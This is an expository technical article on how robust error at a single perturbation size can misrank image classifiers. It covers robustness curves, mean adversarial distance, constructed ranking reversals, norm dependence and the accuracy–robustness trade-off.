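# Why robust error at a single perturbation size can mislead comparisons between classifiers

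## Robust error, perturbation size and the curve that joins them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The classifier is most often a neural network that labels images. The change is often too faint for a person to see, so a photograph can still look like an automobile while the network labels it a truck. The problem is older than image networks, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it back to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter.

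No classifier can withstand every change, because an adversary with no limits could replace a picture of an automobile with a picture of a truck. Any measure of robustness therefore needs a limit on what the adversary may do, and in most of the literature that limit consists of a norm and a size.

A norm is a rule for measuring how big a change is, so a perturbation size can be interpreted only if the norm is known. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, the ℓ2 norm takes the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting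 every scaled number by 8/255 produces a change of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, about 1.74 in ℓ2 and about 96 in ℓ1.

The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change that the adversary may make, measured in the stated norm. Papers also call it the threshold, the budget or the radius. Robust error at size ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as they stand or after some change of size at most ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, write it for a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y as

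robust error(ε) = P( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ).

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. At ε = 0 the adversary cannot change the input, so robust error equals the ordinary error rate and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unchanged inputs.

Some papers count errors differently. Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin" version, which counts any change in prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right, so it is zero at perturbation size zero for every classifier. Another common measure is the attack success rate. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes it only over the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. These measures can rank classifiers differently at the same perturbation size, which is reason enough for some care when comparing papers. Suppose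 one classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, and another has 60% and 36%. The adversary breaks half of the first classifier's correct predictions and 40% of the second's, so the second looks better by attack success rate, although its robust error is higher (64% against 55%).

### The curve as a distribution of distances

For each test input there is a smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Its size is the minimum adversarial distance of that input, and an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. An adversary with perturbation size ε can defeat the classifier on an input exactly when the input's distance is at most ε. So

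robust error(ε) = share of inputs with minimum adversarial distance ≤ ε.

The robustness curve plots robust error against ε. It is the cumulative distribution of the distances, like a plot of the share of a population no taller than each height. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve this way but with robust accuracy on the vertical axis, and count an input as safe at ε if its distance is greater than ε.

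Robust error can never fall as the perturbation limit ε grows, because a larger limit still allows the adversary every change that a smaller one did. Two classifiers' curves differ only in how the distances from inputs to their nearest errors are distributed, and these distributions can be very different.

Suppose two classifiers both label the same five test images correctly when the images are unperturbed. For classifier A, every image has distance 3, in units of 1/255. For classifier B, the distances are 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9. Their robust errors are as follows.

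| Perturbation size (units of 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error of A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust error of B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

At size 2, A has a robust error of 0% and B has 40%. At size 4, A has 100% and B still has 40%. The curves cross because the classifier with the lower robust error changes from A to B, which is called a ranking reversal. A researcher who tests only at size 2 will recommend A, and one who tests only at size 4 will recommend B, even though the classifiers are the same and both measurements are correct.

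### When the ranking cannot reverse

A reversal is impossible when one classifier's curve lies at or below the other's at every size, a relation statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. We can easily check for this on a shared test set by sorting each classifier's distances from smallest to largest and comparing them rank by rank. If the first classifier's distance is at least as large as the second's at every rank, its robust error is no higher at any ε. A's sorted distances are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and B's are 1, 1, 5, 9, 9. A's distances are larger at the first two ranks and smaller at the last three, so the curves cross.

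The condition can hold even when the better classifier does worse on some images. Suppose classifier C has distances 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 on five images, and D has 3, 1, 5, 7 and 8 on the same five. D has the larger distance on the first image. But D's sorted distances are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and C's are larger at every rank, so D's robust error is never lower than C's at any perturbation size.

A classifier with lower clean accuracy has higher robust error at ε = 0, so if it is ahead at any larger size, the curves must have crossed. Such crossings are common because most defences reduce clean accuracy. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has 92.6% clean accuracy, while one trained on adversarially altered images has 87.3%. The defended network starts 5.3 percentage points behind, so its curve must cross the other before it can have lower robust error.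 Researchers know this trade-off well and usually report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, which makes it visible. A crossing between two sizes above zero is easier to miss, because clean accuracy and a single robust figure may not show it.

### The area under the curve is the mean distance

If a single point on the curve can mislead, the obvious remedy is to summarise the whole of it by the area under the robust-accuracy curve. This area has a simple meaning. Consider one image with distance d. It counts as safe at every size below d and as lost from d onwards, so its own little curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width d, with area d. The robust-accuracy curve is the average of these rectangles over all the images, and its area is the average of their areas:

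∫₀^∞ robust accuracy(ε) dε = mean minimum adversarial distance.

The area is 3 for A. For B, the curve is at 100% over a width of 1, at 60% over a width of 4 and at 40% over another width of 4, so the area is 1 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 5. This equals the mean of 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9.

Researchers used the mean distance to measure robustness well before anyone proposed the area. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips its estimated label, which is the margin version of the mean distance. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) notes that the expected distance has the advantage of not depending on the free parameter ε, unlike the share of inputs that an adversary can defeat.

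The mean distance does not capture the shape of the curve. If one curve lies at or below the other throughout, the means will agree with that order. The converse does not hold, since classifier B has the higher mean but is still the worse choice at size 2. Two different curves with exactly the same area must cross, because any lead one has at some sizes must be offset at others. The mean can safely replace the curve only when the distances lie close together. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports a case where they cluster so tightly that the mean is roughly the largest ℓ2 perturbation size at which the network is still 50% robust. Of the two classifiers compared here, only A has distances clustered in this way.

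Most of B's lead in area comes from sizes above 5, which may be of no interest to anybody. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends the area under the accuracy curv​e up to a largest perturbation size, because researchers tend to compare defences at one fixed size, often the one used in training. Stopping at a largest size is equivalent to replacing every distance above that size with the size itself before taking the mean. With a cut-off at 4, A scores 3 and B scores (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/5 = 2.8, so A ranks higher even though B has a much lower robust error at size 4. With a cut-off at 5, A still scores 3 and B scores 3.4. The order flips at 4⅓, so the ranking still depends on the choice of a single size, the cut-off.

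*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adjusts the area differently, dividing it by clean accuracy so that classifiers with unequal accuracy start from the same value. Over the full range of sizes, the result is the mean distance among the inputs that the classifier gets right. This means a much less accurate classifier can score higher. One that is right on only two images in ten, each with distance 10, would score 10 and beat one that is right on all ten, each with distance 9.

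An earlier paper, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016), proposes two numbers instead of one, both of which depend on ε. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input's distance is at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the mean distance of those inputs. A low severity is bad because it means the adversary needs only small perturbations. At size 4, B is better on frequency (40%, against 100% for A), but A is better on severity (3, against 1 for B). Bastani et al. regard frequency as typically more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

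### How researchers measure a curve

All of this requires knowing the distances, which are generally unknown for a large network because finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification is a hard search through thousands of dimensions. Researchers have three ways to estimate the curve.

A fixed-size attack looks for any change within a given perturbation size that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Projected gradient descent, the best-known example, takes many small steps that raise the classifier's loss and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. One run gives one point of the curve, and a researcher can repeat the attack on a grid of sizes to draw the rest. Dong and colleagues instead run a binary search on ε for each image to approximate the smallest size at which the attack succeeds.

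A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest change that causes an image to be misclassified. It returns a distance for each image, so the researcher can get the whole curve from one run by counting how many distances fall at or below each ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this saves computing time.

Biggio and Roli object to the idea that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They argue that a real attacker who could make a larger change would use it to push the classifier into a confident mistake. This is a fair point about attackers, but it doesn't affect robust error, which depends only on whether some change within the limit causes a misclassification. A perfect search for the smallest such change would give the same curve as a perfect search for the most confident mistake within each limit.

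An attack may not find the smallest change that makes a classifier misclassify an image. If it finds one of size 5, the true distance is at most 5, but a better attack might find one of size 4. Attacks therefore give upper bounds on the distances, so the robust error they measure can be too low but never too high. Scionis and colleagues tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. The remaining gap between measured and true distances varies between classifiers, so a weak attack can make the measured curves cross where the true curves do not.

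A certified radius is a perturbation size within which a classifier's prediction on an input provably does not change. For an input that the classifier gets right, it is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes formal methods that determine the distance itself, by encoding the network as a system of logical or arithmetical constraints, and approximate methods that give only the lower bound. If an image has a certified radius of 2 and an attack has succeeded at 5, its true distance lies between 2 and 5. Combining these bounds for every image gives a band that contains the true curve of robust error, with its lower edge set by the attacks and its upper edge by the certificates. The band can be very wide. Carlini and colleagues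 observed in 2019 that exact verification was often intractable even for networks of modest size, and that the best defences without proofs had estimated robustness orders of magnitude beyond what the certified ones could offer.

A measured curve can also show problems with the attack used to measure it. The true curve cannot fall as perturbation size grows, so an attack that succeeds less often at a larger size is probably faulty, as Carlini and colleagues point out. They also advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. A defence that appears to do better at that size has only withstood the particular attack used to test it.

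### An older idea than its name

Göpfert and colleagues introduced the term "robustness curve" in 2019, when they proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of using what they called point-wise measures. They defined the curve for an arbitrary norm, distinguished it from the margin curve, and asked how much its shape depends on the norm.

The idea was not new. Bastani and colleagues had defined the cumulative distribution of distances three years earlier, along with the obvious way to estimate it from a test set, although they treated ε as a parameter to fix and set it at 20/255 in their experiments. Biggio and Roli, drawing on earlier papers from their own group, recommended "security evaluation curves", which show performance under attacks of increasing strength. In their illustration, C2 is the more accurate of two hypothetical classifiers when there is no attack, but C1 overtakes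 it as the perturbation grows. They also reproduce measurements from the vision system of a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected suspicious inputs made some additional mistakes on unchanged images and helped only against small ℓ2 perturbations.

Earlier in 2019, before Göpfert and colleagues' paper, Carlini and colleagues put a curve of accuracy against perturbation size on their checklist for evaluating defences, mainly to catch broken attacks. Göpfert and colleagues treated the curve itself as the quantity to measure, and a single value of robust error as one arbitrary point on it. By the end of that year, Dong and colleagues had used robustness curves to benchmark 16 models, and reported that the perturbation size could change which of two defences looked more robust against an attack.

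Practice was slower to change, and certain sizes had become customary. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they are 0.1 and 0.3 in ℓ∞, and for CIFAR-10 they are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, several of the defences that Dong and colleagues tested were built for 16/255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found no stated reasons for the customary values. A good reason would depend on how far apart the classes lie.

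Risse and colleagues also counted how many perturbation sizes were reported in 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020. Twelve papers gave results for a single size, five gave robust error at two or more, and only the remaining five examined a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, which yields a certified radius for each input and so produces a curve with almost no extra work. A fourth derived an error bound that was already a function of ε. So only one of the 22 papers included a full empirical curve that didn't follow more or less directly from its method. The sample is small and six years old, but single-size comparisons are still in use. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard of robust models, ranks entries by robust accuracy at one reference size for each norm, and Scionis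 and colleagues were still objecting to single-size benchmarks in 2026.

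## Constructed examples in which the ranking reverses at chosen sizes

Risse and colleagues illustrate how single-size comparisons can mislead by drawing two decision boundaries, one smooth and one squiggly, through the same set of points. A decision boundary is the line (or, with more than two input numbers, the surface) where a classifier switches from one label to another. With two classes, the minimum adversarial distance of a correctly labelled input is its distance to the nearest part of the boundary. At perturbation size ε, the smooth boundary has a robust error of 0.5 and the squiggly one has 0. At 2ε, the smooth boundary still has 0.5, but the squiggly one has 1.

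To produce these four numbers, the smooth boundary must come within ε of half the points and stay more than 2ε from the rest. The squiggly boundary must wind between the points, staying more than ε but no more than 2ε from every point.

Testing at several sizes would expose the reversal in this example, but it can still mislead in others. Risse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a distribution of inputs and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower robust error at every size in the first set and the other has lower robust error at every size in the second. So two researchers could each test the same pair at ten sizes and reach opposite conclusions, each supported by all ten results.

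### Two distant boundaries on a line

We can prove this with single numbers as inputs and classifiers that each have one boundary. Suppose the first set of sizes is {1, 3} and the second is {2, 4}. Let A and B be new classifiers, not the ones in the earlier five-image table. A labels numbers below 0 "minus" and numbers above 0 "plus". B does the same but switches at 100. The minus inputs are all slightly below 0 and the plus inputs are all slightly above 100, so both classifiers label every unchanged input correctly.

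| Position of input | Correct label | Share of inputs | Distance to A's boundary | Distance to B's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | minus | 2/9 | 3.5 | 103.5 |
| −1.5 | minus | 2/9 | 1.5 | 101.5 |
| 100.5 | plus | 1/9 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| 102.5 | plus | 2/9 | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| 104.5 | plus | 2/9 | 104.5 | 4.5 |

An adversary with a perturbation size of 4 cannot push a minus input past 100 or a plus input past 0, so only the minus inputs affect A's robust error and only the plus inputs affect B's. We can therefore change either classifier's robust error curve without changing the other's.

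| Perturbation size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error of A | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Robust error of B | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Lower robust error | A | B | A | B |

At size 1, B's robust error is 1/9 higher than A's because of B's input at distance 0.5. A's robust error rises by 2/9 between sizes 1 and 2, so at size 2 it is 1/9 higher than B's. B's rises by 2/9 between sizes 2 and 3, so at size 3 it is again 1/9 higher than A's.

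The same recipe works for longer lists. Write the sizes in increasing order as t₁ < t′₁ < t₂ < t′₂ < … < tₙ < t′ₙ, where A should have the lower robust error at the plain sizes and B at the primed ones. Then place the inputs as follows:

- for A, one input at each distance (tᵢ + t′ᵢ)/2, with weight 2/(4n + 1);
- for B, one input at distance t₁/2 with weight 1/(4n + 1), one at each distance (t′ᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 with weight 2/(4n + 1), and a last one beyond t′ₙ with the same weight of 2/(4n + 1).

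In units of 1/(4n + 1), the robust errors of A and B are 2i − 2 and 2i − 1 at size tᵢ, and 2i and 2i − 1 at size t′ᵢ, so A has the lower error at tᵢ and B has the lower error at t′ᵢ. The two boundaries only need to be far enough apart that no perturbation of a listed size can carry an input to the wrong one. If the two sets of sizes do not alternate, we can add sizes until they do. For example, {1, 2} and {3} become {1, 2} and {1.5, 3}, which is a stricter requirement than the original.

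The published proof seems to contain a slip here. In the October 2020 version, Risse and colleagues put B's middle inputs at (tᵢ + t′ᵢ₊₁)/2 instead of (t′ᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2. The two expressions agree when the sizes are evenly spaced, as in the example above, where both give 2.5. They differ for the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the printed formula gives 5.5. B's robust error at size 3 would then still be 1/9 and A's 2/9, but the theorem requires A's to be lower. The proof also swaps the names of the two classifiers used in the theorem's statement, and the weights add up to one only if the last input, beyond t′ₙ, is included. Without that input, the denominator should be 4n − 1. None of this affects the truth of the theorem.

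The main text of the paper also omits the word "finite", and the claim is false without it. Suppose A must have the lower robust error at every rational size, and B at every irrational size. Robust error never falls as the size grows, so each classifier's error curve has at most countably many jumps. There are uncountably many irrational sizes, so neither curve jumps at some irrational size. B's lead there would extend to all sizes close enough to it, and some of those are rational sizes, where A was supposed to lead.

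A third classifier that switches at 50 would have zero robust error at all four sizes, since every input is at least 50.5 away from its boundary. The ranking of A and B reverses only because both put their boundary right beside one of the classes. The third classifier isn't best at every size either, because its robust error reaches 1 at size 54.5, where A's is still 4/9.

### A limit on alternating leads

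The ranking can reverse any number of times, but the gaps between the two classifiers' robust errors must then be small. Suppose A has the lower robust error at ε₁, B at ε₂, A at ε₃ and so on, over K increasing sizes, and let gₖ be the gap at εₖ.

At ε₁, A's robust error is at least 0, so B's is at least g₁. B's cannot fall, so at ε₂ it is still at least g₁, and A's must be at least g₁ + g₂. By the same reasoning, B's robust error at ε₃ is at least g₁ + g₂ + g₃. Each size adds its lead to the total, and no robust error can exceed 1, so

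g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K ≤ 1.

The smallest of the K leads is therefore at most 1/K. The smooth and squiggly boundaries reach this limit for K = 2, with a lead of 0.5 at each size.

For K = 4, the smallest lead can be at most 1/4, and four equally weighted inputs are enough to reach this limit. Suppose their distances are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 for A, and 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 for B. At sizes 1 to 4, A's robust error is 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and B's is 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4. But reaching 1/4 requires inputs close to both classifiers' boundaries. When the boundaries are far apart, each input can add to the robust error of only one classifier, so the two errors sum to at most 1. At the last size, the higher error is at least K times the smallest lead and the lower is at least K − 1 times it, so the limit falls to 1/(2K − 1), or 1/7 for four sizes. The leads in the worked example are smaller, at 1/9, because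 B's input at 4.5 carries 2/9 of the weight and affects none of the four comparisons.

The limit is tighter if the classifier that leads at the smallest size already makes errors there, because the leads can add up to at most one minus its robust error at that size. If that error is 30%, the leads can total at most 70 percentage points, so a researcher who ignores differences below 5 points could see the order alternate over at most 14 sizes.

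The same reasoning limits how far B could be ahead between two tested sizes at which A has the lower robust error. At any size in between, A's robust error is at most its value at the larger tested size, and B's is at least its value at the smaller one. B's lead therefore cannot exceed A's error at the larger size minus B's error at the smaller size. For example, suppose A's robust error is 20% at 4/255 and 45% at 8/255, and B's is 30% and 50%. B could be ahead by as much as 15 points somewhere between the two sizes. If B's error at 4/255 were 46% instead, B could not be ahead anywhere between them. So although Theorem 1 means that no list of sizes is safe for every pair of classifiers, a short list can be enough for a particular pair.

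### Reversals without a contrived distribution

Theorem 1 proves that reversals are possible but does not establish how often they occur. Its proof starts from the perturbation sizes and then chooses inputs and decision boundaries to suit them, but real data sets and trained networks are not obtained this way. Only measurements can determine how often reversals occur in practice, and Risse and colleagues found some among networks trained on CIFAR-10.

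A reversal arises more naturally when f is the best possible classifier at one perturbation size, g is the best at another, and neither is best at both. Then f has lower robust error than g at the first size and higher robust error at the second, so their error curves must cross. This happens whenever the best decision boundary moves as ε grows.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies these best classifiers for two classes on a line. Consider a boundary at position a with minus on its left and plus on its right. The adversary can defeat the classifier on every plus input up to a + ε and on every minus input from a − ε onwards. If we move the boundary slightly to the right, the classifier loses the plus inputs near a + ε and saves the minus inputs near a − ε. When the densities are continuous, the best position must balance the two:

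density of plus inputs at a + ε = density of minus inputs at a − ε.

The solution generally depends on ε. One exception is when the two classes are mirror images around a, since the densities then balance at a for every ε.

Bell-shaped classes of unequal size give a concrete case. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best robust classifiers for two and three such classes with any degree of imbalance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for two classes and ℓ2 perturbations. On a line, with class means at −μ and μ and a standard deviation of 1, the best boundary for ε < μ is at

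q / (2(μ − ε)), where q = ln(share of minus inputs / share of plus inputs).

The adversary in effect moves each class towards the other by ε. As the overlap grows, the best boundary shifts into the rarer class, because this prevents more errors on the common class than it adds on the rarer one.

Let μ be 2 and let one input in ten belong to the plus class. The best boundary is at 0.73 for perturbation size 0.5 and at 1.10 for size 1. At size 0.5, the classifier with its boundary at 0.73 has a robust error of 3.4%, and the one with its boundary at 1.10 has 3.9%. At size 1, their robust errors are 7.7% and 7.0%, respectively. The ranking reverses because the classes are unequally common, but both differences are under one percentage point. Frank observes that the best boundary often lies within ε of the best boundary for unchanged inputs, so classifiers that are optimal at nearby sizes may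 not differ by much.

One of Frank's examples shows how testing at a single size can hide a crossing. Minus inputs make up a tenth of the data and are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. Plus inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the range from −1 to 1. At perturbation size 1/8, a classifier that always answers plus has a robust error of 10%, the lowest possible. A classifier that answers minus between −1/8 and 1/8 and plus elsewhere has the same robust error, because the adversary can push every minus input except the one at exactly 0 out of this strip but cannot push any plus input into it.

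| Perturbation size | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, plus everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Robust error, minus in the strip | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 17.5% | 25% |

A benchmark that measures robust error only at size 1/8 would show a tie between two unbeatable classifiers, even though the one with the strip is better at every smaller size and worse at every larger size shown.

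### Reversals that occur in one norm only

Except for the smooth and squiggly boundaries, the examples so far all use inputs on a line, where every norm gives the same distance. In higher dimensions, whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total score. To defeat it, the adversary has to bring the score to zero. If ℓ∞ is the norm, the adversary can change every number by ε at once, so the score moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If it is ℓ2, the best direction is along the weights themselves, and the score moves by at most ε times their Euclidean length. If it is ℓ1, the adversary should spend the whole change on the number with the largest weight. This gives the distances that Göpfert and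 colleagues state for a linear classifier with weights w:

- ℓ∞ distance = |score| / (sum of the absolute weights);
- ℓ2 distance = |score| / (Euclidean length of w);
- ℓ1 distance = |score| / (largest absolute weight).

The score is the same in all three, and the denominators depend only on the classifier, so changing the norm multiplies every input's distance by the same factor. Risse and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's robustness curve along the horizontal axis.

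The choice of norm can change the ranking of two linear classifiers, because it can rescale their distances to the decision boundary by different factors. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies a classifier's distances by the sum of its absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of its weight vector. This factor is 1 for a classifier that uses only one of its inputs and √d for one that weights all d inputs equally. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

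Four-pixel pictures are enough to construct a reversal. Classifier F returns the sign of the first pixel, and classifier G returns the sign of the sum of all four. Half of the plus pictures are (2, 1, 0, 0) and the other half are (3, 3, 1, 1). The minus pictures are the same with all signs reversed, so they are at the same distances from each classifier's decision boundary.

| Norm | Distances for F | Distances for G | Lower robust error |
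|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 and 3 | 0.75 and 2 | F, wherever they differ |
| ℓ2 | 2 and 3 | 1.5 and 4 | G has 50% against 0% at size 1.75; F has 100% against 50% at size 3.5 |
| ℓ1 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 8 | G, wherever they differ |

F's distances are the same in all three norms because the only useful change to its input is to a single pixel. G's distances double from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 and again from ℓ2 to ℓ1, which shifts its robust error curve to the right. F's robust error is never higher than G's in ℓ∞, the curves cross in ℓ2, and G's robust error is never higher than F's in ℓ1. If changing the norm had multiplied both classifiers' distances by the same factor, any crossing would have remained, at a size rescaled by that factor. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a similar pair of linear classifiers, one more robust in ℓ∞ and the other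 in ℓ1.

When a decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can change the shape of the robust-error curve as well as its width. Göpfert and colleagues consider a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and place all the inputs at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. In ℓ2, the robust error jumps from 0 to 1 at perturbation size 1. In ℓ∞ and ℓ1, it climbs in steps, because an input's distance to the boundary in these norms depends on the slope of the parabola near that input. Comparing two such classifiers in ℓ2 therefore helps little in predicting whether their robust-error curves cross in ℓ∞.

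For any classifiers, a comparison in ℓ∞ still places some constraint on the comparison in ℓ2, because an input's ℓ2 distance is at least its ℓ∞ distance and at most √d times it. If one classifier's ℓ∞ distances are at least √d times the other's at every rank, its robust error in ℓ2 is also no higher than the other's. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the ℓ∞ distances would have to differ by at least that factor at every rank to settle the ranking in ℓ2.

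## Two linear classifiers whose ranking reverses at a computable size

The ranking of the best classifiers for two bell-shaped classes reversed, but by less than one percentage point. The reversal is far larger for a distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues introduced in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), and a simple formula gives the perturbation size at which it occurs. They built the distribution to show that high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy can be incompatible, and did not calculate that perturbation size.

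The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, which independently follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label.

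The averaging classifier returns the sign of this average and ignores the strong feature. The single-feature classifier returns the strong feature.

### The crossing size

Suppose the adversary has perturbation size ε in ℓ∞. Its best attack on the averaging classifier is to move every weak feature by ε away from the correct label, which moves the average by exactly ε. Multiplied by the label, the average then has mean η − ε and standard deviation 1/√d, and the classifier is right when this product is positive. So

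robust accuracy of the averaging classifier = Φ(√d(η − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The strong feature is always −1 or 1, so an adversary with a perturbation size below 1 cannot change its sign. The single-feature classifier therefore has robust accuracy p at every such size. The two are equal when √d(η − ε) = Φ⁻¹(p), which gives

ε* = η − Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

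If ε* is positive, the averaging classifier has higher robust accuracy at perturbation sizes below ε*, and the single-feature classifier has higher robust accuracy between ε* and 1. Above size 1, both have negligible robust accuracy.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.645 and ε* is about 0.0136.

| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
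| Robust accuracy, averaging | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Robust accuracy, single feature | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues analyse perturbation sizes of at least 2η, which is 0.06 here. At that size the adversary can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Göpfert and colleagues, who plotted the curves of these two classifiers, remark that analyses of this kind typically fix one unfavourable size. The result at 0.06 is correct, but readers cannot infer from it that the averaging classifier is better at 0.01.

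The averaging classifier would be a stronger rival if it also used the strong feature. The most accurate classifier for this distribution adds that feature to the average with a weight of about 0.005. Its clean accuracy is 99.95%, and its robust accuracy is 99.1% at size 0.01 and 91.9% at size 0.02. Using it in place of the averaging classifier moves the crossing only from 0.0136 to about 0.0174.

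In fact no classifier can escape it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

at every ℓ∞ size from 2η upwards. For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that beats the single-feature one on unchanged inputs has δ below 0.05, which puts its robust accuracy at size 0.06 below 95%. Every such classifier has therefore fallen behind by then.

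The proof compares attacked inputs whose strong feature is right with unchanged inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Once the adversary has shifted the weak features by 2η, the two groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, so raising a classifier's accuracy on one group lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. A classifier with clean accuracy near 100% must classify most of the second group correctly, even though that group makes up only 5% of unchanged inputs. It therefore misclassifies most of the first group, which makes up 95% of attacked inputs.

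### How quickly the lead changes

The averaging classifier's robust accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3% as the perturbation size grows from η − 2/√d to η + 2/√d. This range is 4/√d wide, which is 0.04 for 10,000 weak features and 0.004 for a million. The fall is steep because averaging cancels most of the random variation in the features but none of the adversary's changes, which all point the same way.

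With a million weak features and η still at 0.03, the ranking reverses at a perturbation size of 0.0284. At size 0.028, the averaging classifier has 97.7% robust accuracy and the other classifier has 95%. At 0.03, which is only 7% larger, the averaging classifier drops to 50% while the other stays at 95%.

This sensitivity depends on holding η fixed as d grows. Tsipras and colleagues suggest an η proportional to 1/√d, which is enough to keep clean accuracy high. If η is 3/√d, the curve shrinks towards zero as d grows without changing shape, and ε* is always about 45% of η. The reversal then takes place over a range of sizes that is tiny in absolute terms but not relative to the crossing size.

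The reversal also depends on the norm, and it does not occur in ℓ2. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can move all 10,000 weak features by only ε/100 each, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy in the worked example is Φ(3 − ε), which is still 97.7% at size 1. The single-feature classifier has 95% robust accuracy up to that size and 0% beyond it, so the averaging classifier leads at every ℓ2 size.

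### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

When a defence lowers clean accuracy, the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a ranking reversal, with the undefended classifier ahead at size zero and behind at some larger size. Ordinary and adversarial training can produce such a reversal on the distribution above. Adversarial training fits a classifier to inputs that an attack has altered within a chosen perturbation size. Tsipras and colleagues analyse both kinds of training for the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. They prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1% at sizes from 2η upwards, while adversarial training gives robust accuracy p at every size below 1.

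They also measured the trade-off in CIFAR-10 networks. The size in each row below is the ℓ∞ perturbation size used for both adversarial training and testing. "Mixed" networks trained on half unchanged and half attacked images.

| Size | Clean accuracy: ordinary | Clean: mixed | Clean: adversarial | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust: mixed | Robust: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
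| 4/255 | 92.2% | 88.3% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
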